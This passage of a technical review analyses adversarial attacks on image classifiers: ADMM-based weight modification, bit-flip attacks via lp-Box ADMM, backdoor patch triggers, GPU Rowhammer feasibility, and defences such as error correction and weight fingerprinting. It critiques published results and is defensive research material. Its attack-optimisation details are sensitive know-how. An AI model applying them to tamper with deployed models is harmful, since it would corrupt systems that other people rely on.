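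The L2 update can't set individual parameter changes to zero, so the 579 parameters that the L2 attack left unchanged probably never received a gradient, as would happen for weights on inputs that were zero for all ten images. If the L0 attack also started with about 1,431 parameters to choose from, its threshold removed only about 400 of them.

ADMM changed 1,026 weights, but ten changes are normally enough. Suppose the attacker changes only the weights of the target class. The target's logit must rise by a fixed amount on the attacked image and stay the same on the other nine. These are ten linear equations, and ten suitably chosen weights can satisfy them if the ten images' inputs to the layer are linearly independent, as they normally are for different images. Changing only ten weights might do more harm to images outside the set, but the objective doesn't include those.

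The changes are also very large. An L2 norm of 863 over 1,026 changed parameters means a typical one moved by about 27, compared with about 10 in the L2 attack. Trained weights in such a layer are usually well below 1. Zhao and colleagues allow this by assuming that the attacker can set a parameter to any value the number format can represent, which is almost no restriction for ordinary floating-point numbers. Dumont and colleagues report an objection by Rakin and co-authors that this makes the attacks too easy, because embedded devices commonly store weights as 8-bit integers. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values within a range fixed for the layer, which would rule out most changes of this size.

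Another result suggests that the solver stopped well short of the minimum. On MNIST, with one, two or four labels to change, the L0 attack tended to alter fewer parameters as $R$ rose from 200 to 1,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to preserving more images, which keeps the modified model closer to the original. But an extra requirement cannot lower the minimum. If the 200 images are among the 1,000, any change that works for all 1,000 also works for the 200, so a sparser solution existed at $R = 200$ and the attack did not find it.

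The L2 attack has the same problem in the table above, where its norm falls from 344 to 226 as $R$ doubles from 10 to 20. This is harder to explain, because the logits are linear in the last layer's parameters, so the L2 problem is convex and has no poor local minima. One possible cause is that the linearised steps get shorter as $R$ grows, so the attack has made a smaller change by the time it stops, whatever the minimum is.

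### Label changes against retained accuracy

Zhao and colleagues ran the modified networks on the full test sets of 10,000 images to see how well the preserved images protect the model's general accuracy.

| Images in all (R) | MNIST, S = 1 | MNIST, S = 16 | CIFAR-10, S = 1 | CIFAR-10, S = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85.2% | 29.7% | 57.7% | 18.3% |
| 100 | 96.9% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 200 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 35.4% |
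| 500 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 78.5% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 76.4% |
| Original network | 99.5% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Preserving more images greatly improves the attacked model's accuracy. With 16 labels to change, raising $R$ from 50 to 1,000 lifts accuracy from 29.7% to 96.9% on MNIST and from 18.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10. Most of the gain comes by $R = 200$ on MNIST but takes until $R = 500$ on CIFAR-10.

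The smallest accuracy losses are 0.8 percentage points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, for one changed label and $R = 1{,}000$. On MNIST, test errors rise from about 50 to about 130, so the attack adds about 80 unintended errors for one intended error. Anyone who reran the same test set would notice, because a network normally gives the same answers each time. The paper doesn't specify whether the 1,000 images in the attack came from the test set. If they did, the loss could be larger on new images.

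Zhao and colleagues report that, when changing one label, the attacks by Liu and colleagues lose 3.86 points on MNIST and 2.35 on CIFAR-10 in the best case. The fault sneaking attack loses less, but it also uses 999 labelled images. At $R = 50$ it loses 14.3 points on MNIST, far more than the attacks by Liu and colleagues. It starts to lose less than they do at $R = 100$ on MNIST, and only somewhere between 200 and 500 on CIFAR-10. The advantage may therefore come mostly from the extra images, and a fair test of ADMM would give both methods the same images.

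This need for images also weakens one of the attack's advantages, which is that the attacker doesn't have to know the training or test data. The attacker still has to collect several hundred similar images and label them correctly.

The objective may cause some of the drop in accuracy. Each margin loss reaches zero as soon as the required label's score equals the highest score among the other labels, so the attack can leave preserved images on the decision boundary. Similar test images may then be misclassified. A positive margin $\kappa$ for the preserved images might preserve more accuracy, but the fault sneaking attack fixes the margin at zero.

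### A ceiling of about ten

The attack changed nearly all the requested labels when $S$ was below 10. With larger $S$, the success rate dropped and the number of labels changed stayed at around ten. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the network has "a tolerance for the sneaking faults" of ten.

The experiments changed only the last layer, so they can't support a claim about the whole network. They didn't repeat the test on the first fully connected layer, which has a hundred times as many parameters.

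The last layer doesn't obviously have such a limit either. The argument about ten equations extends to larger sets. Each class has 200 weights, so the attacker can freely choose every label for up to about 200 images with linearly independent inputs. If the ceiling also appeared at $R = 50$ or 100, the last layer can't have caused it.

For $R = 1{,}000$ the equations no longer guarantee a solution, and the 16 new labels could conflict with the 984 old ones. In the last layer, requiring one class to score higher than another on a given image is a linear inequality in the parameters. Each image has nine of these, so the labels are compatible if 9,000 linear inequalities in 2,010 unknowns have a solution. Linear programming can determine this exactly, and it would be practical at this size. Zhao and colleagues did not report such a test, so their ceiling is only the number that their solver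 reached.

The solver itself could limit how many labels the attack can change. It takes a single gradient step per round, and when $R$ is large, the sum of losses includes far more preserved images than attacked ones. The weights $c_i$ could compensate for this imbalance, but the paper doesn't give their values. The results would look the same whether the solver failed beyond ten labels or the layer couldn't accommodate an eleventh.

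Later work showed that changes to the last layer can redirect far more than ten images if the images have something in common. In *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022) designed a small patch, called a trigger, together with a change to the last layer. In an ImageNet network, flipping an average of 3.4 stored bits sent 95.63% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class when they carried the patch. Accuracy on images without the patch fell by 0.05 points. In 2025, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* described an attack of this type that flips a single bit.

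Much of these attacks' effect comes from the patch, though. On CIFAR-10, attacks using a patch that covered a quarter of the image needed an average of only 0.1 flipped bits. Redirecting thousands of images that share a patch amounts to adding one rule, while ten unrelated images with different targets may need ten rules. The ceiling could still exist for unrelated images, but it doesn't limit how many errors an attacker can cause.

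### Tests on larger networks

Bai and colleagues also provide the most useful independent test of the fault sneaking attack. They ran its L0 version and the gradient descent attack on two families of image classifiers, ResNet and VGG, which are larger and more accurate than the networks in the original experiments. Because the weights were 8-bit or 4-bit integers, they had to adapt both attacks, and they counted the bits each attack flipped. Each attack tried to change the label of one image at a time, for 1,000 images per network. Unlike the gradient descent attack, the fault sneaking attack also tried to preserve the classifications of extra labelled images, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet. The 8-bit results are as follows.

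| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after fault sneaking | Accuracy after gradient descent | Bits flipped, fault sneaking | Bits flipped, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 88.38% | 86.73% | 186 | 27 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 88.80% | 85.51% | 254 | 22 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.50% | 69.27% | 69.26% | 441 | 19 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 73.31% | 73.28% | 73.29% | 1,030 | 197 |

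The fault sneaking attack changed the label in at least 96.8% of attempts in the table and in all attempts on the ImageNet VGG. The gradient descent attack succeeded slightly more often, in at least 99.8% of attempts.

ADMM did badly on sparsity. The fault sneaking attack flipped between 4 and 24 times as many bits as the older heuristic across the eight combinations of network and precision. The comparison is a little unfair to the attack, because it tries to minimise the number of changed parameters, and changing one 8-bit parameter can flip one to eight bits. But this can't explain the whole gap. On the ImageNet ResNet, the attack flipped 441 bits, which must involve at least 55 weights, while the heuristic flipped 19 bits and so changed at most 19 weights. By the same calculation, the attack changed more weights in six of the eight cases, but the other two can't be decided this way.

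Bai and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, so they had little reason to tune the baselines carefully. But that applies to both baselines, and the simpler one did much better. This result fits the evidence from the MNIST network, where ADMM's solutions were also far from the sparsest available.

The fault sneaking attack preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 1.7 points on ResNet and 3.3 on VGG. This agrees with the original comparison, and the preserved images are again a likely reason. On ImageNet, neither attack noticeably reduced accuracy. Part of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of classes, since misclassifying every image of one class would lower accuracy by up to 10 points with ten classes but only 0.1 with a thousand.

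Two changes to the networks increased the number of bits the fault sneaking attack had to flip. Doubling the width of the 8-bit ResNets raised it from 186 to 271 on CIFAR-10, but only from 441 to 450 on ImageNet. Piece-wise clustering, a training method that penalises weights close to zero, raised it to 246 on CIFAR-10 and 730 on ImageNet, but also lowered the networks' accuracy by about 1 point and 6 points respectively. The attack still succeeded at least 98.5% of the time.

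All these results assume a white-box attacker and come from simulations in which researchers edited the stored numbers in software, not by injecting faults into real memory. Hardware faults act on bits, and a full-precision parameter normally occupies 32 of them. Changing 1,026 such parameters to unrelated values would probably require flipping more than ten thousand bits, so the number of changed parameters, which the attack minimises, can greatly understate the physical effort.

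## Binary formulations: selecting pixels and flipping stored bits

The fault sneaking attack minimises the number of changed parameters, but hardware faults act on bits, so an attacker has to decide whether to flip each bit. An attack on an image involves a similar decision about each pixel. Since 2020, researchers have represented both decisions with binary variables and solved the resulting problems with lp-Box ADMM, a version of ADMM for such variables.

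### What one flip does to a weight

Storing weights as short integers saves memory and computation. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, attack networks stored this way. An 8-bit weight has the value

$$w = \Delta\,(-128v_8 + 64v_7 + 32v_6 + 16v_5 + 8v_4 + 4v_3 + 2v_2 + v_1),$$

where each $v_i$ is 0 or 1 and $\Delta$ is a step size shared by the whole layer. Suppose $\Delta$ is 0.01 and the stored integer is 5.

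| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Integer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000101 | 5 | 0.05 |
| $v_1$ | 00000100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| $v_4$ | 00001101 | 13 | 0.13 |
| $v_7$ | 01000101 | 69 | 0.69 |
| $v_8$ | 10000101 | −123 | −1.23 |

Flipping any single bit changes one parameter, so the L0 count of changed parameters is the same for every flip, even though flipping the most significant bit moves the weight 128 times as far as flipping the least significant. A small change can also take many flips. The integer 0 is stored as 00000000 and −1 as 11111111, so with a quantization step of 0.01, moving a weight from 0 to −0.01 flips all eight bits. Neither the number of changed parameters nor the L2 norm of the change measures how many bits an attacker has to flip.

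### Replacing 0 or 1 with a box and a sphere

Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can't get from 0 to 1 if no value in between is allowed. The usual remedy is to allow every value from 0 to 1, solve that easier problem and round the answer. Wu and Ghanem (2016), in *ℓp-Box ADMM*, object that the rounded answer may violate the problem's other constraints and need not be even locally optimal. In one of their clustering problems, the solution before rounding assigns every item equally to all the clusters, so it gives no basis for choosing a cluster for any item.

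They instead replace the yes-or-no requirement with two continuous constraints that together are exactly equivalent to it:

$$\{0,1\}^n = [0,1]^n \cap \Big\{x : \lVert x - \tfrac12\mathbf{1}\rVert_2^2 = \tfrac n4\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, the first set is the unit square and the second is the circle centred at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with radius $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. The radius equals the distance from the square's centre to each corner, so the circle passes through all four corners. Every other point of the square is closer to the centre, so the square and the circle meet only at $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

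The same argument works for any number of variables. Inside the box, each $(x_i - \frac12)^2$ is at most $\frac14$, and it equals $\frac14$ only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. The $n$ terms therefore add up to $\frac n4$ only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1. Wu and Ghanem prove the result for every positive exponent $p$, hence the "lp" in the name, but the attacks use only $p = 2$.

ADMM then gives each constraint its own copy of $x$. The copy $u_1$ must lie in the box and the copy $u_2$ on the sphere, and each has a scaled dual variable. Both updates are projections, meaning that they move to the nearest permitted point:

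$$u_1 = \min(1, \max(0,\, x + s_1)), \qquad u_2 = \tfrac12\mathbf{1} + \frac{\sqrt n}{2}\cdot\frac{x + s_2 - \frac12\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x + s_2 - \frac12\mathbf{1}\rVert_2}.$$

The first clips each value to the range from 0 to 1. The second adjusts the distance from the centre while keeping the direction. The main variable $x$ then moves to reduce the loss while staying near both copies, and each dual variable adds up the remaining difference between $x$ and its copy, as in the two-copy version.

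We can see how the projections work by applying them in turn to $(0.9, 0.3)$, without the loss or the dual variables. The nearest point on the circle is $(1.13, 0.18)$, and the box cuts this back to $(1, 0.18)$. Two more rounds give $(1, 0.12)$ and $(1, 0.07)$, so the values approach $(1, 0)$. From $(0.9, 0.5)$, however, the projections reach $(1, 0.5)$ and stay there, because both treat 0 and 1 symmetrically. When a value is tied at 0.5 like this, the loss has to push it towards 0 or 1.

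Wu and Ghanem prove convergence to a binary solution only for quadratic objectives, and they assume that the dual variables settle. This assumes much of the result, because each change in a dual variable is proportional to the disagreement between $x$ and a copy, so the dual variables can settle only if the copies come to agree with $x$. Wu and Ghanem say they can't guarantee that the dual variables always settle, although this happened in all their experiments.

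The experiments are more encouraging. One task was to divide a picture of 500,000 pixels into foreground and background, a problem for which another algorithm finds the exact optimum. lp-Box ADMM reached an objective value within 0.4% of that optimum, compared with 3.6% for the box constraint alone. But a neural network's loss is much less regular than this quadratic objective.

### Choosing which pixels to change

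In 2020, Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, applied the method to images. Their attack, SAPF, separates where the image changes from how much it changes. It writes the change as $\delta = q \odot G$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of $q$ is a magnitude, and each entry of $G$ is 1 if the attack changes that value and 0 otherwise. The problem is

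$$\min_{q,\,G}\; \lVert q \odot G\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x + q \odot G) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i G_i = k,\; G \in \{0,1\}^N,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the target label.

Unlike the L0 attack of Zhao and colleagues, SAPF fixes the number of changes in advance and penalises their size. On the two-pixel classifier with $k = 1$, there are two possible selectors. Changing only the first pixel requires a change of 0.5, and changing only the second requires 1, so the smallest successful change is $(0.5, 0)$, slightly smaller than the L0 loop's 0.512. With $k = 2$, the smallest successful change is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and SAPF's objective does not favour changing only one pixel.

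SAPF starts with every entry selected and every magnitude at zero. It then alternates between gradient descent on $q$ with $G$ fixed and lp-Box ADMM on $G$ with $q$ fixed. It runs for at most ten rounds, each with 2,000 gradient steps per variable. While $G_i$ is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to $q_i$ is also zero, so the magnitude of an unselected entry stays at its last value. The entry can still return in a later round, unlike a pixel that Carlini and Wagner's attack has frozen.

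Fan and colleagues call the selected entries pixels, but $G$ has a separate entry for each colour value. On CIFAR-10, SAPF always reached the target label and changed an average of 539 of the 3,072 values, far more than the 19 or so that Zhao and colleagues reported for ADMM's L0 attack. The 539 mostly reflects the choice of $k$, which Fan and colleagues set to roughly match the number of changes in their run of Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also tried values of $k$ down to 20 on CIFAR-10. With fewer changes, the L2 norm and the largest single change increased, while the sum of absolute changes decreased.

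The selector also makes it easy to favour compact regions. Fan and colleagues divide the image into 350 regions and add the L2 norm of the selector in each one to the objective. For a vector of zeros and ones, this norm is the square root of the number of selected entries. Twenty selected entries therefore add $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ to the penalty if they share a region, and 20 if each is in a different region. Unlike StrAttack's penalty, this one depends only on where the changes are, so it doesn't shrink them.

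SAPF has no convergence guarantee, because gradient descent solves both updates only approximately. Fan and colleagues say it always converged in their experiments, but *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports that the official code did not converge on ImageNet in its comparison of sparse attacks.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Bai and colleagues' 2021 attack changes the label of one chosen image by flipping bits in the last layer. Let $b$ be the original bits and $\hat b$ the new ones. The objective is

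$$\min_{\hat b}\; \mathcal{L}_1(\hat b) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_2(\hat b) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat b \in \{0,1\}^n,\; \lVert b - \hat b\rVert_2^2 \le k.$$

The first loss pushes the target's logit up and the original class's logit down. The second is the cross-entropy on the extra images whose labels the attack tries to preserve. Only the weights of the original class and the target class can change. In ResNet-18 each class has 512 eight-bit weights in the last layer, so there are $2 \times 512 \times 8 = 8{,}192$ bits to decide.

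The limit on flips uses the squared L2 norm of the difference between the original and modified bits. Each flipped bit adds 1 to the squared norm and each unchanged bit adds 0, so it equals the number of flips, which is the L0 count. This holds for any binary variables, and the squared L2 norm has a useful gradient, unlike the L0 count.

The sum of squares equals the number of flipped bits only once every bit is 0 or 1. During the run, twenty bits could each be halfway between their old and new values, and the sum would be just $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. The method therefore depends on the box and sphere constraints to push each bit to 0 or 1. A third extra variable, which is nonnegative, turns the limit on flips into an equation with its own dual variable. Each round projects the extra variables, takes five gradient steps on $\hat b$ and updates the dual variables.

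Bai and colleagues stop when $\hat b$ is within a squared distance of 0.0001 of both copies, or after 2,000 rounds. With 8,192 bits, this tolerance can leave some undecided. If three bits are exactly 0.5 and the rest are exactly 0 or 1, the vector lies inside the box and its squared distance from the sphere is about 0.00007, which is below the threshold. The final answer may therefore need rounding, which can change the label or raise the number of flips above $k$, so an implementation has to check both again afterwards.

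Restricting the attack to the last layer makes the problem much easier than the attacks on images. The logits are linear in that layer's stored bits, so both losses are convex if the bits can take fractional values, and the difficulty comes from requiring each bit to be 0 or 1. If we also ignore the other images, we can find the fewest flips needed to change the label exactly, because each flip shifts a logit by a known amount that doesn't depend on the other flips. Bai and colleagues do not report this minimum, which would be a useful benchmark for separating the flips needed to change the label from those that protect the other images.

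The attack reached the target label for all 1,000 images on every network. The table compares it on 8-bit weights with T-BFA, a heuristic attack on stored bits.

| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after ADMM | Accuracy after T-BFA | Flips, ADMM | Flips, T-BFA | Success rate, T-BFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 88.20% | 87.56% | 5.57 | 9.91 | 98.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 86.06% | 89.83% | 7.40 | 14.53 | 96.7% |
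| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.50% | 69.41% | 68.71% | 7.37 | 24.57 | 79.3% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 73.31% | 73.28% | 73.09% | 69.89 | 363.78 | 84.5% |

Bai and colleagues highlight their ResNet-18 result, in which an average of 7.37 flips lowers accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points, or about 45 more errors on 50,000 images. On CIFAR-10 the attack is much less stealthy and lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 points. One possible reason is that the first loss requires more than a changed label. On CIFAR-10 it pushes the target's logit to 10 above the strongest original rival's and the original class's logit to 10 below that rival's.

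T-BFA is not quite a fair comparison, because it tries to redirect every image of one class. The gradient descent and fault sneaking attacks, which took 19 and 441 flips on ResNet-18, are closer comparisons. The fault sneaking attack also uses ADMM, so its much higher count suggests that counting bits instead of parameters matters a great deal. Bai and colleagues didn't solve their bit-level problem with any other method, so we can't tell from the results how much lp-Box ADMM itself contributes.

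The counts may also be higher than necessary. For ResNet-18, the search starts with a limit of five flips and tries up to eight values of $\lambda$. If all of them fail, it doubles the limit to ten, although six flips might have been enough. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the search starts at 50, so the average of 69.89 gives little evidence about whether a much smaller attack exists. The attack also takes longer than the gradient descent attack, at 113 seconds per image versus 0.7 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 223 versus 62 on the ImageNet one.

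In their 2022 extension, the patch attack described earlier, Bai and colleagues optimise the patch's pixels along with the bits, so the problem combines continuous and binary variables, as in SAPF. The attack can flip bits in the last-layer weights of any class, about 4.1 million bits on ResNet-18. It still needs fewer flips than the single-image attack, 3.4 on average, because the patch produces much of the effect.

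Earlier attacks on stored bits chose the bits greedily. The first, which Rakin and co-authors published in 2019, ranks bits by their gradients and adds flips step by step until the network's answers are no better than random. It is designed to cause general damage, so its flip counts aren't comparable with those of an attack that must change one label and preserve the rest. In *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, which Dong and co-authors published in 2023, the attacker also takes part in training, and releases a model that behaves normally but has been prepared so that about one flip makes it malicious. A low flip count in that setting is weak evidence about the robustness of an honestly trained network.

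### Can an attacker flip any chosen bit?

Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker can precisely flip any bit in memory, but their simulations don't test this assumption. The best-known way for software to flip bits is Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy use of one row of cells disturbs bits in neighbouring rows. Researchers have studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

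In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large networks. They found eight flips across the four memory banks they tested on an Nvidia A6000 but none on an RTX 3080 or an A100, possibly because of differences in the memory chips or operating conditions. In *GDDRHammer*, a later study of GPU memory, Hu, Brown and colleagues also stress that the 2025 result was obtained on little hardware.

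Eight flips on a card with 48 gigabytes of memory give an attacker little choice of bits. An attack that needs seven particular bits works only if all seven can be flipped on that machine. The number of flips is therefore an incomplete measure of risk, because a larger set of vulnerable bits may be easier to flip than a smaller set of stable ones. Bai and colleagues don't report a more realistic experiment that allows only a small random fraction of the bits to change and measures how the success rate falls.

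Reducing a network's overall accuracy requires much less control. Lin and colleagues reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet networks to below 1% with a single flip each, in one case from 80% to 0.1%. These networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the flipped bit was the highest bit of a weight's exponent. If that bit is 0, flipping it multiplies an ordinary weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. In the 8-bit format with $\Delta = 0.01$, one flip can change a weight by at most 1.28. Many weights have an equally destructive bit, so the attacker doesn't need to flip a particular one.

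The attack also requires the attacker to share a GPU with the victim. Cloud service operators are therefore most at risk, and home and office users much less so, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Nvidia said in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform, its design and its settings.

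### Protecting stored weights

Nvidia recommends error correction, which stores extra check bits with each block of data to find and repair a flipped bit. Lin and colleagues observed only isolated flips, which error correction can repair. It is optional on the A6000, where it can slow a network down by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. The newer H100 and RTX 5090 have error correction built into their memory chips, which probably hides single flips. It could still fail if several bits flip in the same block.

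Error correction changes what an attack has to minimise. If seven flips fall in seven different blocks, the memory repairs all of them and the attack has no effect. The bit attacks discussed here limit only the total number of flips, so their counts don't show how many flips an attack would need on a machine with error correction.

Other defences check the weights while the model is in use. An operator can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights before deployment and periodically compare it with a new one. A single flipped bit changes the fingerprint even if it doesn't affect accuracy, so the second loss in Bai and colleagues' objective doesn't help the attacker evade this check. But the model remains exposed between checks, and the operator has to keep the original fingerprint where the attacker can't alter it. Bai and colleagues also mention defences that reconstruct damaged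 weights, but they don't test their attack against any of these methods.

The experiments include two defenses meant to make the network itself harder to attack. One is piece-wise clustering, which discourages weights close to zero during training, and the other is doubling the network's width. The table gives the results of the single-image attack on 8-bit ResNets.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 flips | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet flips |
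|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.16% | 5.57 | 69.50% | 7.37 |
| Piece-wise clustering | 91.01% | 18.93 | 63.62% | 51.11 |
| Double width | 94.29% | 8.79 | 71.35% | 8.48 |

Both defences make the attack need more flips, but it still succeeded on every image. Clustering has the larger effect, with about seven times as many flips on ImageNet. Strengthening the clustering penalty helps only up to a point. On CIFAR-10, a penalty five times as strong raised the count to 25.52 flips and lowered accuracy to 88.03%. Doubling that penalty lowered accuracy further, to 85.65%, and the count was slightly lower at 24.60.

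## Comparisons with other solvers for sparse attacks

Most results so far come from the researchers who designed the ADMM attacks. Other groups have since built sparse attacks that keep a single copy of the change, and two of them ran ADMM attacks as baselines. Their work gives some evidence on whether splitting is necessary or simpler solvers find equally sparse changes with less computation.

### Hard thresholding without a second copy

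The homotopy attack is the closest alternative, because it also minimises the exact count by hard thresholding. Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, pose the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; f(\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon,\;\; 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1,$$

where $f$ is a loss for the target label and $\lambda$ is the price of each changed value. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 so that the changes are hard to see.

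They solve it by proximal gradient descent. Each iteration takes an ordinary gradient step to $a = \delta - \frac{1}{L}\nabla f(\delta)$, then minimises $\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_0 + \frac{L}{2}\lVert\delta - a\rVert_2^2$ exactly within the limits. As in ADMM, we can choose the cheaper option for each entry separately, which is either zero or the permitted value $\bar a_i$ nearest to $a_i$:

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases}\bar a_i & \text{if } a_i^2 - (\bar a_i - a_i)^2 > 2\lambda/L,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

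When $a_i$ is already within the limits, this is hard thresholding with a cut-off of $\sqrt{2\lambda/L}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $L = \rho$, the formula is the same as ADMM's update of the sparse copy, but ADMM starts the gradient step from the model copy, while this attack starts it from the sparse change itself. This attack has no second copy to bring into agreement and no dual variable, and it always tests the network on the change it would return.

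Where the loss is smooth and no limit applies, proximal gradient descent with $\lambda = 1$ and $L = \rho$ stops at the same points as ADMM. At these points, changed entries have zero gradient and are no smaller than the cut-off, and unchanged entries have a gradient of magnitude at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$. ADMM can therefore stop at any poor solution where proximal gradient descent can, so any advantage has to come from the path it takes to a solution.

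Proximal gradient descent and ADMM take different paths. In proximal gradient descent, an entry at zero must pass the cut-off in a single step, or the threshold resets it to zero. ADMM's model copy and dual variable carry partial progress into the next round. Zhu and colleagues deal with these resets by starting with a high penalty weight $\lambda$ and lowering it in stages, each of which starts from the previous solution. This gradual change from an easy problem to a harder one is called a homotopy.

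The two-pixel classifier shows the effect of $\lambda$. Let the loss be $\max(0, 1 - 2\delta_1 - \delta_2)$, let $L$ be 10 and allow changes of up to 1. The first gradient step from zero reaches $(0.2, 0.1)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the cut-off is 0.224, so both entries return to zero and every later step repeats the first. With $\lambda = 0.15$ the cut-off is 0.173, so only the first entry remains. The next two steps give $(0.4, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0)$, and the attack succeeds with one changed pixel. Starting with $\lambda = 0.04$ would give a cut-off of 0.089, and the first step would change both pixels.

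On a real network, slightly lowering the sparsity penalty can add many new entries at once, so Zhu and colleagues limit how many entries each stage may add. If the attack hasn't succeeded and the average size of the changes is far below $\epsilon$, the attack isn't making full use of the entries it already has. They then run gradient descent on those entries alone before adding more. The attack stops as soon as it succeeds.

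### Fewer changed values, but larger changes

Zhu and colleagues compared their attack with StrAttack, SAPF and GreedyFool. GreedyFool is a greedy method that selects values with large gradients and then drops the unnecessary ones. The CIFAR-10 network has the same design and the same 80% accuracy as the one in the ADMM papers, and the ImageNet network is again Inception v3. Every attack reached its target on every image. The table gives averages over nine target labels.

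| Attack | CIFAR-10, values changed | CIFAR-10, L2 length | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, values changed | ImageNet, L2 length | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 289 | 0.606 | 0.43 | 10,837 | 3.176 | 71 |
| SAPF | 518 | 0.362 | 100 | 54,743 | 0.980 | 1,590 |
| StrAttack | 546 | 0.501 | 143 | 55,410 | 1.144 | 2,243 |
| Homotopy | 165 | 0.580 | 23 | 2,706 | 2.134 | 517 |

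In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues claim that their homotopy attack changes 42.91% fewer values on CIFAR-10 and 75.03% fewer on ImageNet. These figures are relative to GreedyFool, the strongest baseline. Compared with the two ADMM attacks, SAPF and StrAttack, the homotopy attack changed about 70% fewer values on CIFAR-10 and 95% fewer on ImageNet, and it was three to six times as fast. Zhu and colleagues attribute the speed to running their algorithm once, while the ADMM attacks need several complete runs to find suitable weights.

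The baselines seem to have worked properly. StrAttack's counts are within about 12% of those originally reported, and SAPF's CIFAR-10 count is slightly below the original.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the solver, because the attacks minimise different things. SAPF and StrAttack both penalise the squared L2 length of the perturbation, which favours many small changes. The homotopy attack limits each change to 0.05 but doesn't penalise its size, so every change can be close to that limit. On CIFAR-10 the absolute changes add up to almost the same total for all three attacks (8.0 for homotopy, 7.5 for SAPF and 8.3 for StrAttack), but the homotopy attack changes only a third as many values. On ImageNet, the L2 length of its perturbation is also about twice that of the other two.

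Zhu and colleagues did not test ADMM on their own objective, though they could have done so by using the thresholding rule above for the sparse copy. They also left out the L0 attack by Zhao and colleagues, which does minimise the exact number of changed values. That attack changed about 19 values on CIFAR-10, but it did not limit each change to 0.05, so its result is not comparable with 165.

An experiment on the parts of the homotopy attack helps show which ones matter. Proximal gradient descent with a simple search for $\lambda$ changed 283 values on CIFAR-10 and 13,582 on ImageNet. Lowering $\lambda$ in stages, without the other additions, changed 223 on CIFAR-10 but 16,343 on ImageNet, which was worse than the simple search. The full attack changed 168 and 2,889. Most of the gain on ImageNet therefore came from limiting the number of new entries and making full use of existing ones.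 An ADMM attack could apply the same two rules to its sparse copy.

Zhu and colleagues also write that StrAttack and SAPF converge slowly and sometimes unstably, especially when the attack must be very sparse. Their running times support the claim of slow convergence, but no experiment in the paper tests the claim of instability. Neither ADMM attack failed in their tables, where both changed several hundred values or more. The best independent support for instability is the report in *AutoAdversary* that SAPF's official code did not converge on ImageNet, although Zhu and colleagues did obtain SAPF results on that dataset.

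### The L1 substitute

SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, replaces the number of changed pixels with the L1 norm and treats the decision boundary as locally flat, which makes each step easy. To cross a flat boundary with the smallest total change, an attack changes the pixel with the largest effect per unit of change until that pixel reaches its limit, then moves on to the next.

The result can still differ from the sparsest change. Suppose the rival class leads by 1. The first pixel lowers the lead by 2 per unit but can change by only 0.05 before it is fully white. The second lowers the lead by 1 per unit and can change by 1. The smallest L1 change is $(0.05, 0.9)$, with a total of 0.95. Changing only the second pixel, by 1, gives a slightly larger total but alters one pixel instead of two.

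SparseFool has done badly in later tests, though worse in some than in others. Cinà and colleagues, who designed σ-zero, ran it on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small changes to the whole image. With at most 50 changed values, the success rate was 19%, and the median attack changed all 3,072 values in the image. In another test, on a different network with similar training, SparseFool left only 49% of images correctly classified when it could change 20 pixels, or at most 60 values. A sparse attack that changes every value has probably malfunctioned, so the first result may reflect the implementation or its settings as much as the L1 norm.

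### Masks multiplied by magnitudes

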